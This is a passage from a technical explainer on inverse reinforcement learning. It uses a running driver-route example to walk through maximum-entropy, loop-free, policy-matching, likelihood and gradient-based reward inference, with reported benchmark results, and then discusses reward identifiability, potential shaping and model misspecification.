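2. Sample one trajectory from the expert's demonstrations and one from the new policy.
3. Move w in the direction of the expert trajectory's features minus the policy trajectory's features.

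If the driver's sampled trip takes the motorway and the model's takes the scenic route, the third step uses a gradient of (1, −1). This estimate is very noisy, but for the three routes its average equals the true gradient, because with a single choice per trip one policy update solves the inner problem. In longer tasks the policy lags behind the reward, which biases the gradient. Zeng and colleagues control this by updating the reward in steps small enough for the policy to keep up.

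The number of updates needed to bring the gradient within ε of zero provably grows as 1/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many updates. When the reward is linear in the features, the objective is concave and a point with zero gradient is a global optimum, but with a neural network reward it could be a poor local optimum. The guarantee also assumes accurate soft Q-values. In practice the policy update requires learning too, and *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) notes that its implementation runs several steps of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for each reward update.

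### The same estimator in economics

Economists developed this model separately and call it dynamic discrete choice. In their version the agent makes no mistakes, but each time it chooses, every action carries an extra random reward that the agent can see and the researcher cannot. For example, a driver might take the back road one morning because of roadworks on the motorway. If these extra rewards are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q_soft). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that both approaches lead to the same soft Bellman equations.

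The economist John Rust fitted such a model in 1987 to decisions about when to replace bus engines. In his nested fixed-point algorithm, an inner loop solves the Bellman equations for the current parameters, and an outer loop adjusts the parameters to raise the likelihood. Maximum causal entropy uses the same double loop. An economist interprets the weights differently, however, treating all ten trips as optimal and attributing the 10% on the back road to mornings when it was the best route.

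### Removing the loop

Economists also found early on that observed choice frequencies already reveal differences in value, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* builds on this. In the soft model, log π(a | s) = Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s). Substituting the definition of Q_soft and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V_soft(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′)

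An ordinary classifier can estimate π from the demonstrations, which leaves V_soft as the only unknown on the right. To find it, the researcher fixes the reward of one action in every state, for instance by setting the reward for "do nothing" to zero. The equation for that action is then linear in V_soft, so regression can solve it, and no step requires planning under a trial reward.

For the driver, the fixed action is the back road, with reward 0. There is no later step, so V_soft = −log 0.1 = 2.30. The reward is log 0.6 + 2.30 = 1.79 for the motorway and log 0.3 + 2.30 = 1.10 for the scenic road. This gives the maximum-entropy weights without iteration.

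The calculation depends heavily on how well the classifier estimates the probabilities of rare actions. If the driver had never taken the back road, log π for that action would be minus infinity. The paper therefore extends the method to other conditions, such as fixing the average reward over all actions, and reports that this is more stable when the fixed action is rare or there are many actions. Any such condition is an assumption that researchers cannot test using the demonstrations.

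Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, adapt the idea to continuous actions. They first train a diffusion policy, a model that turns random noise into expert-like actions through small corrections. These corrections point in the direction that increases both log π and Q_soft. The method uses them to recover Q_soft up to an unknown constant in each state, estimates that constant with a separate network, and then computes the reward from the Bellman equation. The result is a neural network, so it has no feature weights to read.

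Chen and colleagues compared the method with eight others on six simulated tasks, including mazes and robot manipulation. It took 0.43 to 1.87 hours per task, including the time to train the diffusion policy, and was about two to three times faster than the next fastest method. The single-loop method of Zeng and colleagues was the slowest on every task, at 9.5 to 18.5 hours. Removing the inner loop from the algorithm evidently doesn't guarantee a short running time, though the comparison ran every method for the same number of steps and did not measure how soon each reached a good answer.

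Chen and colleagues also measured the correlation between each learned reward and the true reward. The loop-free method averaged 0.77 and the single-loop method 0.69. IQ-Learn, which learns a Q-function and derives the reward from it, averaged 0.53. This supports an earlier objection by Zeng and colleagues that IQ-Learn sacrifices reward accuracy. The loop-free method got worse with fewer demonstrations, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its reliance on expert actions as reference points for the Q-values.

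## Gradient methods that match the expert's actions

Maximum-entropy methods adjust the weights until the model collects the same features as the expert. Another family of methods plans with trial weights, compares the planned actions with the expert's, and changes the weights to reduce the difference. Gergely Neu and Csaba Szepesvári introduced this approach in their 2007 paper *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*. Later papers call it policy matching.

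Gradient methods that match the expert's actions are meant to combine two ways of imitating an expert. The first trains a classifier to predict the expert's actions, which is the right goal, but it has little data from states the expert rarely visits. The second infers a reward, which can be used with a model of the environment to choose actions in those states too.

### The squared loss

Policy matching minimises

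J(w) = Σ_s d_E(s) Σ_a [ π_w(a | s) − π̂_E(a | s) ]²

where d_E(s) is the fraction of the expert's time spent in state s, and π̂_E(a | s) is the fraction of visits to s on which the expert took action a. The planned policy π_w is a Boltzmann policy:

π_w(a | s) = exp(βQ*_w(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*_w(s, b))

Q*_w is the optimal Q-value under the reward w·φ. A large β makes the policy almost always choose the best action, and a β near zero makes it almost random. Doubling β halves the fitted weights, so their overall size depends on the modeller's choice of β.

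For the driver's three routes, each Q-value is the route's reward. With β = 1, the formula is the same as the maximum-entropy model's, and the loss is zero at w = (1.79, 1.10).

The two models give different weights in the two-junction version of the journey, where the driver first either takes the motorway or drives on. The 3 to 1 split between the scenic road and the back road at the second junction again gives w₂ = 1.10. Driving on at the first junction therefore has an optimal Q-value of 1.10, so the 60 to 40 split there gives w₁ = 1.10 + log 1.5 = 1.50, instead of 1.79. Policy matching allows for mistakes at the current junction, but its Q-values assume that the driver makes none afterwards.

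### The derivative of the optimal Q-value

Differentiating the Boltzmann policy gives

∂π_w(a | s)/∂w = β π_w(a | s) [ ψ(s, a) − Σ_b π_w(b | s) ψ(s, b) ]

where ψ(s, a) is the derivative of Q*_w(s, a) with respect to w. Finding ψ looks difficult because changing the weights can also change the optimal policy. But Q*_w(s, a) is the maximum, over all policies, of w·μ, where μ is the feature expectations from taking action a and then following the policy. For a fixed policy this is linear in w, with slope μ. A small change in w usually leaves the best policy as it was, so ψ is the feature expectations of the greedy policy, the one that always takes an action with the highest Q-value:

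ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Σ_b π(b | s′) ψ(s′, b), where π is greedy

Each entry of ψ satisfies the usual equation for a Q-value, with one feature in place of the reward. Each gradient step therefore requires planning once to find the greedy policy, then evaluating that policy once per feature.

Neu and Szepesvári prove that this formula holds almost everywhere, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights. For example, suppose a side road with no reward of its own leads to a choice between a motorway, with features (1, 0), and a scenic road, with features (0, 1). Without discounting, the optimal Q-value of taking the side road is max(w₁, w₂). Its derivative is (1, 0) when w₁ is larger, (0, 1) when w₂ is larger, and undefined when they are equal. The soft value, log(exp(w₁) + exp(w₂)), has a derivative everywhere, which changes smoothly and equals (0.5,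 0.5) when the weights are equal.

The maximum also makes the loss non-convex, so gradient descent can stop at a local minimum. Suppose the driver takes this side road nine times out of ten and otherwise takes a back road with reward zero. If the observer sees only this choice and β = 1, then (2.20, 0) and (0, 2.20) both fit this behavior exactly, but their midpoint, (1.10, 1.10), predicts the side road only 75% of the time.

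Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, smooths out the kink by replacing the maximum with an average of the Q-values, weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities. This weakens the guarantee for planning, because Vroman leaves open whether repeated updates with this average converge when there is no final time step.

### Natural gradients

The direction of an ordinary gradient step depends on the units of the features. At w = (0, 0) and β = 1, the driver's loss falls fastest in the direction (0.178, −0.022). If the observer scores scenery from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the model can make the same predictions with a scenery weight one tenth as large, but the direction of steepest descent becomes (0.178, −0.222). Each unit of the new weight also has ten times the effect, so the step now mainly makes the scenic road less attractive.

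A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy. Let H be the matrix of derivatives of the action probabilities with respect to the weights. A small step Δ changes the probabilities by HΔ, whose squared length is ΔᵀGΔ, with G = HᵀH. The update is

w ← w − α G†∇J

G† is the pseudoinverse of G. It acts as an inverse in the directions that change the policy and gives zero in the others, so the update still works when G has no ordinary inverse. This happens when many weight vectors give the same policy, for example because two features are copies of each other.

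For the driver, a natural gradient step with α = 0.5 goes from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.6), the same point that Newton's first step on the maximum-entropy likelihood reached. With the 0 to 10 scenery score, it goes to (1.5, 0.06), which predicts the same behaviour. Natural gradients also help on plateaus. When the model gives one route almost all the probability, large changes in w hardly affect its predictions, so ordinary gradient steps become tiny. Multiplying by G† makes them larger.

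### The grid and sailing tests

Neu and Szepesvári tested the method on a 10 by 10 grid with five random features, where each move succeeded 70% of the time. An optimal expert provided ten demonstrations of 100 steps each. They ran the method with natural gradients, plain gradients and RPROP, which adapts a separate step size for each weight, and compared the results with Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method. The errors below are the squared loss between the expert's policy and the optimal policy for the learned reward.

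| Features given to the learner | Natural gradient | RPROP | Plain gradient | Max-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the true reward | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| With random errors added | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

The random errors were as large as half of each feature's maximum. In another test, Neu and Szepesvári mixed the features with a random matrix, which keeps the true reward linear in the mixed features. The max-margin error rose to 0.0702 and the plain gradient's to 0.0256, though the plain gradient eventually reached good solutions. The mixing had little effect on natural gradients and RPROP.

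The error measure favours the gradient methods because they minimise it. The max-margin method aims to match the expert's value, which a policy can do while choosing different actions. However, Neu and Szepesvári gave the max-margin method some advantage by reporting the best policy it found in 100 iterations.

Their second test was a sailing problem, in which a boat has to cross a small lake quickly while the wind changes at random. The boat can sail in eight directions, and there are six features, with true weights of −1, −2, −3, −4, −100,000 (for sailing into the wind) and −3. On a 4 by 4 lake, the natural gradient method chose the wrong action in significantly fewer states than the max-margin method.

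### Why the scale of the features matters

Neu and Szepesvári attribute the max-margin method's weakness to how it measures distance. Suppose the expert's feature expectations are (0, 1), the learner's are (−0.01, 1), and both true weights are 0.71. The expert earns 0.71 and the learner about 0.70. But if the true reward uses the first feature scaled up 1,000 times, the same learner earns about −6.4, even though the method still measures a distance of only 0.01.

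This does not contradict Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which assumes small weights, because the true weight on the first feature is 710 in the learner's units. But a designer who doesn't know the weights can't check that assumption. The problem arises only because real matches are approximate, since an exact match would be safe in any units. In policy matching, the units affect the path plain gradient descent takes, but not which policies have a low loss.

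### Replacing the squared loss with a likelihood

An alternative is to choose the weights that make the expert's actions most probable. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), trace this method to a 2009 paper by Lopes, Melo and Montesano on a learner that asks the expert what to do in states where it is unsure. That version gave each state its own reward, so, as Vroman notes, its estimates were unreliable in states the expert had not visited. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues instead used weights on features in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (2011), which also sorts demonstrations into groups with different rewards.

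For M observed state-action pairs, the average log-likelihood and its gradient are

ℓ(w) = (1/M) Σ_i log π_w(a_i | s_i)

∇ℓ(w) = (β/M) Σ_i [ ψ(s_i, a_i) − Σ_b π_w(b | s_i) ψ(s_i, b) ]

The gradient compares the expert's features with the model's, as in maximum entropy, but one action at a time. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method multiplies the same likelihood by a prior.

Ratia and colleagues show that ℓ(w) is also a measure of how well two policies match:

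ℓ(w) = Σ_s d_E(s) Σ_a π̂_E(a | s) log π_w(a | s)

If some weights reproduce the expert's action frequencies exactly, maximum likelihood and the squared loss both select them. Otherwise the two criteria can give quite different weights. Suppose three routes have 0, 1 and 2 stretches of motorway, and in ten trips the driver takes the route with two stretches nine times and the route with none once. With the number of stretches as the only feature and β = 1, maximum likelihood gives a weight of 1.72 and the squared loss gives 2.80. The predicted probability of the route with no motorway is 2.6% with the first weight but only 0.3% with the second. The logarithm in the likelihood heavily penalises a near-zero probability for something the driver did, whereas the squared loss adds only about 0.1², or 0.01, for that route.

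Vroman shows on a 5 by 5 grid how much a single demonstration can reveal. The expert takes one of many equally short paths to a goal, some of which cross puddles, and its path happens to avoid them all. This path is more probable if puddles have a lower reward than dry ground, so the method gives the highest reward to the goal and the lowest to puddles. Even with these rewards, the probability of the demonstrated path is only 0.17.

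In a larger test, Vroman compared seven methods on a 16 by 16 grid. With enough demonstrations, maximum likelihood and policy matching produced the best policies. Maximum causal entropy put its highest weight on the region that was second best under the true reward, but it ran for 100 iterations while the others ran for 1,000.

### Likelihood, policy matching and multiplicative weights

Ratia and colleagues compared maximum likelihood, policy matching, and Syed and Schapire's multiplicative weights on the sailing problem, using 5,120 demonstrations. The expert's return was −11.76. They tried three ways to compute ψ. The full version repeats the recursion for ψ until it converges. The direct version assumes the policy stays fixed when the weights change slightly, and solves the resulting linear equations. The one-step version applies the recursion only once.

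| Method | Calculation of ψ | Return | States where the action matches the expert's | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Full | −11.76 | 93.87% | 332 |
| | Direct | −11.76 | 93.91% | 53 |
| | One-step | −11.76 | 94.53% | 35 |
| Policy matching | Full | −1,630 | 90.90% | 376 |
| | Direct | −2,035 | 91.05% | 48 |
| | One-step | −416 | 93.91% | 37 |
| Multiplicative weights | Full | −15,440 | 83.87% | 523 |
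| | Direct | −395 | 85.43% | 48 |
| | One-step | −16,814 | 86.29% | 35 |

Maximum likelihood matched the expert's return every time. Policy matching chose the right action almost as often, and in one case equally often, but its return was far lower. Ratia and colleagues found that most of the shortfall came from a few moves into the wind, each of which reduces the return enormously. The squared loss may be part of the reason, because it penalizes rare mistakes less than the log-likelihood does. If the expert never takes an action and the model gives it a small probability p, the squared loss is of order p², while the log-likelihood falls by about p.

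For maximum likelihood, the direct calculation was about six times faster than the full one. Its equations have the same solution as the full recursion, although Ratia and colleagues call it an approximation, because away from the kinks a small change in w leaves the greedy policy unchanged. The unchanged accuracy is therefore unsurprising. The large change in the results for multiplicative weights is harder to explain, and Ratia and colleagues say it needs further investigation. The one-step version really is an approximation, but maximum likelihood worked just as well with it.

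The gaps were smaller on two grids designed to require careful routes. In one, the agent had to follow a narrow passage past a pit. With the full calculation, maximum likelihood earned 0.987, compared with 0.996 for the expert, and the other two methods earned over 0.95. Their lower scores came mainly from runs that got stuck in local minima. On the other grid, all three came close to the expert.

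### Finding the reward without planning

All of these methods plan again each time the weights change. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, avoid planning during the search. They start from the fact that if the expert's policy is optimal, no small change to it can improve its value. (They call their method GIRL, a name that Ratia and colleagues had already used for maximum likelihood.)

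Suppose a driver chooses a speed v. One feature, v, represents progress, and the other, −v²/2, represents fuel and risk. The value is w₁v − w₂v²/2, and its derivative with respect to speed is w₁ − w₂v. If the driver chooses v = 1.5, the derivative is zero only when w₁ = 1.5w₂. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 gives w = (0.6, 0.4). The observer finds these weights without computing the best speed for any trial weights.

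In general, the expert's policy π_θ has d adjustable parameters θ. Its value is w·μ(θ), so the gradient of the value with respect to θ is Dw, where D is the matrix of derivatives of the feature expectations. The method solves

minimise ‖Dw‖², subject to w ≥ 0 and Σ_i w_i = 1

This problem is convex. The constraints rule out the zero vector, and they also require the designer to know the sign of each weight. The learner can estimate D from n demonstrations alone:

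D̂ = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ] [ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t, a_t) ]ᵀ

Each term multiplies a demonstration's total features by the direction in θ that makes its actions more probable. If θ is unknown, the learner first fits a policy to the expert's actions by maximum likelihood.

Pirotta and Restelli tested the method on linear-quadratic control problems, in which an agent steers a system towards a target while trading off error against effort. The estimated weights became more accurate with more demonstrations. Subtracting a baseline from each total reduces noise without biasing the estimate. In the two-dimensional problem, ten demonstrations with a baseline gave better weights than 1,000 without one. In a five-dimensional problem with 1,000 demonstrations, solving for the weights by linear algebra took about 1.7 seconds, while an iterative version took at least 257 seconds.

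### When a zero gradient misleads

The method works poorly on the driver's ten trips. If θ contains an adjustable score for the motorway and another for the scenic road, and the probability of each route is proportional to the exponential of its score, with the back road's score fixed at zero, then

D = [ 0.24, −0.18 ; −0.18, 0.21 ]

Dw is zero only when w = (0, 0). Under the constraints, the minimum is at w = (0.48, 0.52), which ranks the scenic road above the motorway although the driver took the motorway twice as often. The method has no model of mistakes, so it assumes the driver chose this mixture of routes because it was optimal. As before, the mixture would be optimal only if the routes tied, and the constraints rule that out. Pirotta and Restelli warn that the weights are reliable only if the remaining gradient is small, and that how small depends on the problem.

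A zero gradient can also be uninformative. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (2023) shows that an optimal policy must have a zero gradient, but not that every policy with a zero gradient is optimal. If the driver almost always takes the back road, small changes to either score barely affect the choice of route, so D is close to zero. Every w then passes the test, including weights under which the back road is the worst route.

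With too many features, the equations cannot determine the weights. In the speed example, one equation fixes the ratio of two weights, but it could not fix the two ratios that a third feature would require. Pirotta and Restelli recommend having at least as many policy parameters as features, or adding a criterion such as a preference for few non-zero weights. They also remove constant and duplicate features beforehand.

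Sampling noise does most damage when the features' gradients point in similar directions. Let ε be the largest error in any feature's estimated gradient, and let ρ be the radius of the largest ball, of one dimension less than the number of features, that fits inside the convex hull of those gradients. If ε is less than ρ, Pirotta and Restelli show that the error in the weights is at most

√( 2(1 − √(1 − (ε/ρ)²)) )

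The bound is about 0.10 when ε is a tenth of ρ, and about 0.52 when ε is half of ρ. When ε equals ρ, the bound is √2, the largest possible distance between two permitted weight vectors.

They also tried the mountain-car problem, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The expert acted at random 10% of the time. Their method did better than the others with very few samples, but ranked in the middle with more. The reward had 49 features, while the policy used only a linear function of the state for each action, which means nine parameters in the standard version with three actions. The demonstrations alone therefore could not have determined the reward weights. The test measured only how quickly the learned policy reached the goal.

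### Later work on gradient methods

*Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) addresses the problem that many rewards can give a zero gradient. Its method constructs features that span the rewards with this property, then uses second derivatives to choose the reward that most penalises departures from the expert's policy. In the speed example, this criterion distinguishes a speed at the top of the value curve from one at the bottom. The method also removes the need to design features by hand, but its weights no longer refer to quantities that a person chose.

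*Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) accounts for noise in D̂ by finding the nearest matrix that gives a zero gradient for some permitted w, with uncertain entries allowed to move further than well-estimated ones. If the true weights are unique and the error covariance is known, the expected error in the weights shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, under some conditions on the matrices. However, the problem is no longer convex in general. The method also still assumes an optimal expert, so more trips would not help it explain the driver's mixture of routes.

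The covariance matrix has one row and one column for every entry of D̂, so with 1,000 policy parameters and 50 features it would have 2.5 billion entries. *LiMIIRL* (2021) tested the method only on a simple problem, partly because the method used too much memory. The paper also notes that estimating the covariance requires more than one demonstration per agent.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) drops the assumption that the expert has finished learning. It uses observations of an agent that is still improving and assumes that each change in the agent's policy follows the gradient. Suppose a new driver's speed rises from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.32. If each change is proportional to w₁ − w₂v, the increases of 0.2 and 0.12 imply that w₁ = 1.5w₂, so the weights are again (0.6, 0.4). The observer recovers them before the driver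 reaches the best speed of 1.5. The method depends on the agent learning by small gradient steps, which is plausible for many artificial agents but much less certain for people.

Chen and colleagues' loop-free method (2026) also avoids planning, but it uses the gradient with respect to the expert's actions instead of the expert's policy parameters. It relies on a soft model, in which the expert's choices vary even at the optimum, so this variation is evidence about the reward.

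## When demonstrations determine the weights

If the three-route driver follows the assumed model, an observer with unlimited trips could work out both of the driver's weights exactly. Such weights are called identifiable. In other problems, two different sets of weights predict identical behaviour, so an observer cannot tell them apart from any number of demonstrations.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) calls a model identifiable if two rewards lead to the same distribution of behaviour exactly when the rewards are equivalent. It uses two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker standard, the totals of the two rewards differ by the same constant on every path from a given start. Under the stronger, the rewards differ by the same constant for every state and action. Predicting routes requires only the weaker standard, but interpreting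 the reward on a single road requires the stronger.

Having too little data is a separate problem. The standard error of the driver's weights in the least certain direction falls from about 1.5 after ten trips to about 0.05 after 10,000. For weights that aren't identifiable, more trips don't reduce the error, although the fitting routine still returns a number. Gradient ascent, for example, never moves the weights in a direction that leaves the likelihood unchanged, so their component in that direction keeps its starting value.

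### Scale and noise

As in policy matching, the size of the fitted weights depends on the assumed precision β, because the choice probabilities contain only the product βw. The ten trips give w = (1.79, 1.10) when β = 1 and w = (0.90, 0.55) when β = 2. The maximum-entropy formula fixes the scale by setting β to 1.

Only the ratio of the two weights is meaningful, not their size. If another driver's shares were 78%, 20% and 2%, the fitted weights would be twice as large. We can't tell from the trips alone whether that driver cares twice as much about motorways and scenery as the first driver, or cares the same amount and makes fewer mistakes.

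### Weights that cancel on every path

If the back road also has its own feature, the three routes have features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The weights (1.79, 1.10, 0) fit the trips, but so do (6.79, 6.10, 5). Every trip uses exactly one route, so adding 5 to each weight adds 5 to every trip's total reward and doesn't change the probability of choosing each route.

The log-likelihood is flat in direction v when v·f(ζ) is the same on every path. Otherwise, moving the weights along v makes some paths more likely relative to others, and enough demonstrations would reveal the change. Demonstrations therefore cannot determine the weights along directions in which v·f(ζ) has zero variance. These directions make up the null space of the feature covariance matrix.

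For the driver with three features, the covariance matrix at w = 0 has 2/9 on the diagonal and −1/9 elsewhere. Each row sums to zero, so v = (1, 1, 1) is in the null space. The model gives every path a positive probability for any w, so the null space doesn't depend on w. A researcher can therefore run the test before collecting any demonstrations. If trips begin in different places, v·f(ζ) only has to be constant among paths with the same start, so the researcher should compute the covariance separately for each start.

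Whether demonstrations can determine a fixed reward per step depends on the environment. They can if some paths have more steps than others, as with the penalty per road segment for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, but not if all paths have the same number of steps.

When outcomes are random, the test must use expected totals. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has 10 more reward than the others. Paths differ in how often they visit this state, but the agent can't influence how often that happens, so it acts at random with or without the extra reward. In general, a direction v is unlearnable for a maximum causal entropy expert if, for each starting state, v·μ(π) is the same for every policy.

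### Potential shaping

Potential shaping changes a reward by adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to each move from s to s′, where Φ assigns any number to each state. Along a path, the discounted additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀) and a final term, which vanishes if the path never ends or if it ends where Φ is zero. All paths from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount.

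In the two-junction version of the driver's journey, the link road is the road between the junctions. Without discounting, setting Φ = 3 at the second junction and 0 elsewhere turns reward A below into reward B.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Link road | 0 | 3 |
| Scenic road | 1.10 | −1.90 |
| Back road | 0 | −3 |
| Total for link and scenic roads | 1.10 | 1.10 |
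| Total for link and back roads | 0 | 0 |

Under reward B, the driver loves the link road and dislikes both roads after it. Both rewards predict exactly the same trips.

The null-space test detects this if each of the four roads has its own feature. Two independent changes to the weights then shift every trip's total reward by the same amount. One is (0, 1, −1, −1), which moves reward from the later roads to the link road, and the other is (1, 1, 0, 0), which adds 1 to every trip. With only the motorway and scenic features, neither change is possible, so (1.79, 1.10) is identifiable, but only because the observer has assumed that the link road and the back road are worth nothing.

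### Places the expert never goes

Gleave and Toyer point out that rewards consistent with the same demonstrations may imply different optimal behaviour, perhaps only in states the expert never visited. Suppose an island that none of the observed trips could reach has a ferry. The total for the ferry feature is zero on every path, so its weight is in the null space. The weight on scenery, however, also applies to a scenic road on the island, if the observer is right that the driver values scenery equally everywhere.

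If a driver could take a ferry but never does, and we assume the driver is optimal, we learn only that the ferry is no better than the best alternative. In a noisy model, each trip without the ferry is evidence against it, and the ferry's fitted weight falls without limit. The weight is still identifiable, because a driver who behaved as the noisy model assumes would eventually take the ferry.

### What one noisy expert can reveal

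Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits an expert who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. They assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the size λ of the bonus, and the expert's exact probability of taking each action in each state. The rewards that fit are

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

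This is the equation that recovers a reward without planning, except that v can now be any function of the state. Cao and colleagues prove that any v the observer chooses is the soft value function for the resulting reward, and that π is the resulting policy. Any two rewards obtained this way differ by potential shaping, averaged over the next state.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 rewards, but the policy supplies only 40 independent numbers because the 5 action probabilities in each state add up to one. The remaining 10 unknowns are the values of v, which the policy doesn't determine. An observer can reduce this ambiguity by restricting the reward to a few features, as long as no combination of them amounts to potential shaping.

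A deadline can also remove the ambiguity. If nothing follows the last step, the expert's last action depends only on immediate rewards. The action before it also depends on the value of the next state. Changes in behaviour as the deadline approaches therefore help to separate immediate rewards from later ones, provided the reward function stays the same over time.

Kim and colleagues study deterministic environments with a separate reward for each state-action pair. When the agent can get from any pair to any other, demonstrations with a long enough horizon determine the reward up to a constant exactly when no number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. On a chessboard where each move must change the colour of the square, every cycle has even length. Adding 1 to the reward on black squares and subtracting 1 on white squares changes the total for all paths of a given length from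 a given start by the same amount, so no one can learn this contrast from behaviour. If the agent can stay still on one square, the contrast becomes learnable. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a scientist who studies mice in a maze to let the mouse stay put.

Cao and colleagues extend the result to random environments with sufficiently varied actions. They also study rewards that depend only on the state. When moves are deterministic, such a reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states, where a link joins two states that can both directly follow the same state. The chessboard also fails this condition. Observers can partly test whether the reward depends only on the state, because many policies are inconsistent with every such reward.

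### Observing the expert under different conditions

Changing how much later rewards count also helps separate them from immediate ones. Suppose a second driver has the same reward for each road, but discounts whatever follows the link road by half. Under reward A, this driver takes the link road on 25% of trips, compared with 40% for the original driver. Under reward B, the share rises to 60%, because the driver enjoys the link road now and cares less about the unpleasant roads later. We can therefore tell from the second driver's trips which reward is right.

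Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Two experts share a reward and an entropy bonus but have different discount factors or transition probabilities. The observer knows these for both experts. The reward is then identifiable up to a constant if the two settings differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this can fail, which is that shaping the reward with one potential in the first setting and another in the second could give the same new reward in both. For example, a different discount factor doesn't help if all actions in a state lead to the same next states, because the choice of action then doesn't depend on future rewards.

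In a numerical test with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues gave a fitting routine the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95. From six random starting points, it found rewards that reproduced the policy but were not the true reward. When they also gave it the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, it consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

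Real data contain sampling errors, which matter more when the two settings are similar. For the two drivers, the value of reaching the second junction is the difference in their log-odds of taking the link road, divided by the difference in their discount factors. With factors of 1 and 0.5, this division doubles any error in the log-odds difference. With factors of 1 and 0.9, it multiplies the error by ten. The theorem is less useful for people than for artificial agents because an observer rarely knows people's discount factors.

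### How quickly the estimate improves

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much data an observer needs. They first choose the fitting reward with the smallest average square over the states and actions that the expert visits. For the three-route driver, who faces the same choice every day, this gives 0.39 for the motorway, −0.31 for the scenic road and −1.40 for the back road. The differences between routes are the same as before, but the average reward over the driver's choices is now zero.

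The method fits a policy to the expert's actions by maximum likelihood, takes its logarithm, and removes the part that shaping could have produced. The main assumptions are:

- The demonstrations form one long run of N steps, which forgets its starting point after about τ steps.
- The observer knows the discount factor and the size of the entropy bonus.
- Every policy the method considers gives each action at least some fixed minimum probability.
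- The observer can carry out the last step exactly, which requires the transition probabilities and the expert's long-run frequency of visits to each state.

If the family of policies has a fixed number of parameters and includes the expert's policy, the mean squared error in the reward shrinks in proportion to τ/N, up to logarithmic factors. Belomestny and colleagues also give a method that doesn't require the family to include the expert's policy, but it adds approximation errors.

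Learning is much slower if the observer assumes only that the Q-values vary smoothly with a d-dimensional state. For Q-values with bounded slopes, the squared error shrinks roughly as N^(−2/(2 + d)). Halving the error takes about 4 times as much data with two dimensions and 64 times as much with ten. No method can improve this exponent in the worst case.

These bounds limit the estimate's distance from the chosen reward. If the driver's true reward is B, the estimate can converge to the chosen reward and still be wrong about the link road.

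### When the model of the expert is wrong

All these results assume that the observer has the right model of how the expert chooses. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which mistakes in the model are harmless when data are unlimited. Their stricter standard requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, and their looser one requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

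For both the Boltzmann policy and maximum causal entropy, assuming the wrong noise level passes the stricter test because it only rescales the reward. No other mistake about how the expert chooses passes the test for either model.

The Boltzmann model does better by the looser standard. It finds the right optimal policies whenever the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. For example, if the true weights are (1, 0.5) and the driver takes the motorway on 60% of trips, the scenic road on 10% and the back road on 30%, the fitted weights are (0.69, −1.10). These correctly rank the motorway first but wrongly rank the scenic road below the back road.

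Even this looser guarantee can fail if the expert maximises causal entropy, because such an expert may take a suboptimal action most often. Suppose a driver of this kind can take a motorway worth 0.5 or a link road that leads to two back roads worth 0 each. The driver takes the motorway with probability e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 2), or 45%. An observer who instead assumes the Boltzmann model, the other of the two most common models of a noisy expert, gets the preference backwards and concludes that the motorway is worth 0.19 less than a back road.

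The model of a perfectly optimal expert fails both tests for every kind of mistake. None of the three models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the observer has the wrong transition probabilities or discount factor. Suppose, for example, that the driver values the motorway and the scenic road equally, at 1.10 each, and discounts whatever follows the link road by half. The driver's shares are again 60%, 30% and 10%. An observer who assumes no discounting infers that the motorway is worth 1.79 and the scenic road 1.10.

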